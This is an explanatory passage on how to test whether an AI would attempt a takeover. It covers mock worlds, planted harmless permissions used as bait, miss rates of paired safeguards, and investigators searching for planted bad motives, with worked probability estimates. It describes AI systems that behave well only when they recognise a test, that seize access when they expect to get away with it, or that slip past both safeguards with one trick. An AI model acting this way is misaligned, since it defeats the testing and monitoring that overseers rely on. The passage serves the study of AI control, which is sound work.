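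An AI's decision to attempt a takeover presumably depends on whether it believes it could succeed, so a mock world could test whether it would try, provided the AI mistook that world for reality. But the argument is about an AI that can tell a test from reality. Such an AI might behave well in every mock world because it knew that nothing there was real. The claim that an AI would attempt a takeover when the attempt would really succeed is therefore untestable for now, even if every prediction about the other features has been tested.

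Smaller opportunities can give some indirect evidence. The retailer could leave a real but harmless permission within the agent's reach, such as access to an empty account, and vary how likely the agent is to get away with taking it. If the agent takes it more often as its chances of getting away with it improve, it responds to opportunity the way the takeover argument requires. If the rate stays flat, that is only weak evidence against such a tendency, because an empty account isn't much of a temptation.

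Testers can also measure whether an attempt would get past the safeguards, whatever the AI's goals. Suppose tests show that each of two safeguards misses 1% of attempts. Multiplying these rates gives a one in 10,000 chance that both miss an attempt, but only if they fail independently. *R-BED* (2026) uses a standard bound that doesn't assume independence and allows both to fail in up to 1% of attempts, which would happen if the same trick defeated both. The measured rates also apply only to the kinds of attempt that the testers tried, and a more capable AI might try others.

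Another approach is to plant a known bad motive in a model and see whether investigators can find it without waiting for the disaster. Suppose they detect 80% of planted motives and raise a false alarm for 10% of harmless models. Someone who thinks a new model has a 50% chance of having such a motive should lower that estimate to about 18% if the investigators find nothing.

That calculation assumes that planted motives are as easy to find as ones that training produces by accident. If this assumption has only a 50% chance of being true, and if the investigators are no more likely to flag a bad model than a harmless one when it is false, a clean result lowers the probability to only about 38%. Researchers could test whether the investigators' success depends on how a motive got there by planting motives in several ways and comparing how often the investigators find them.
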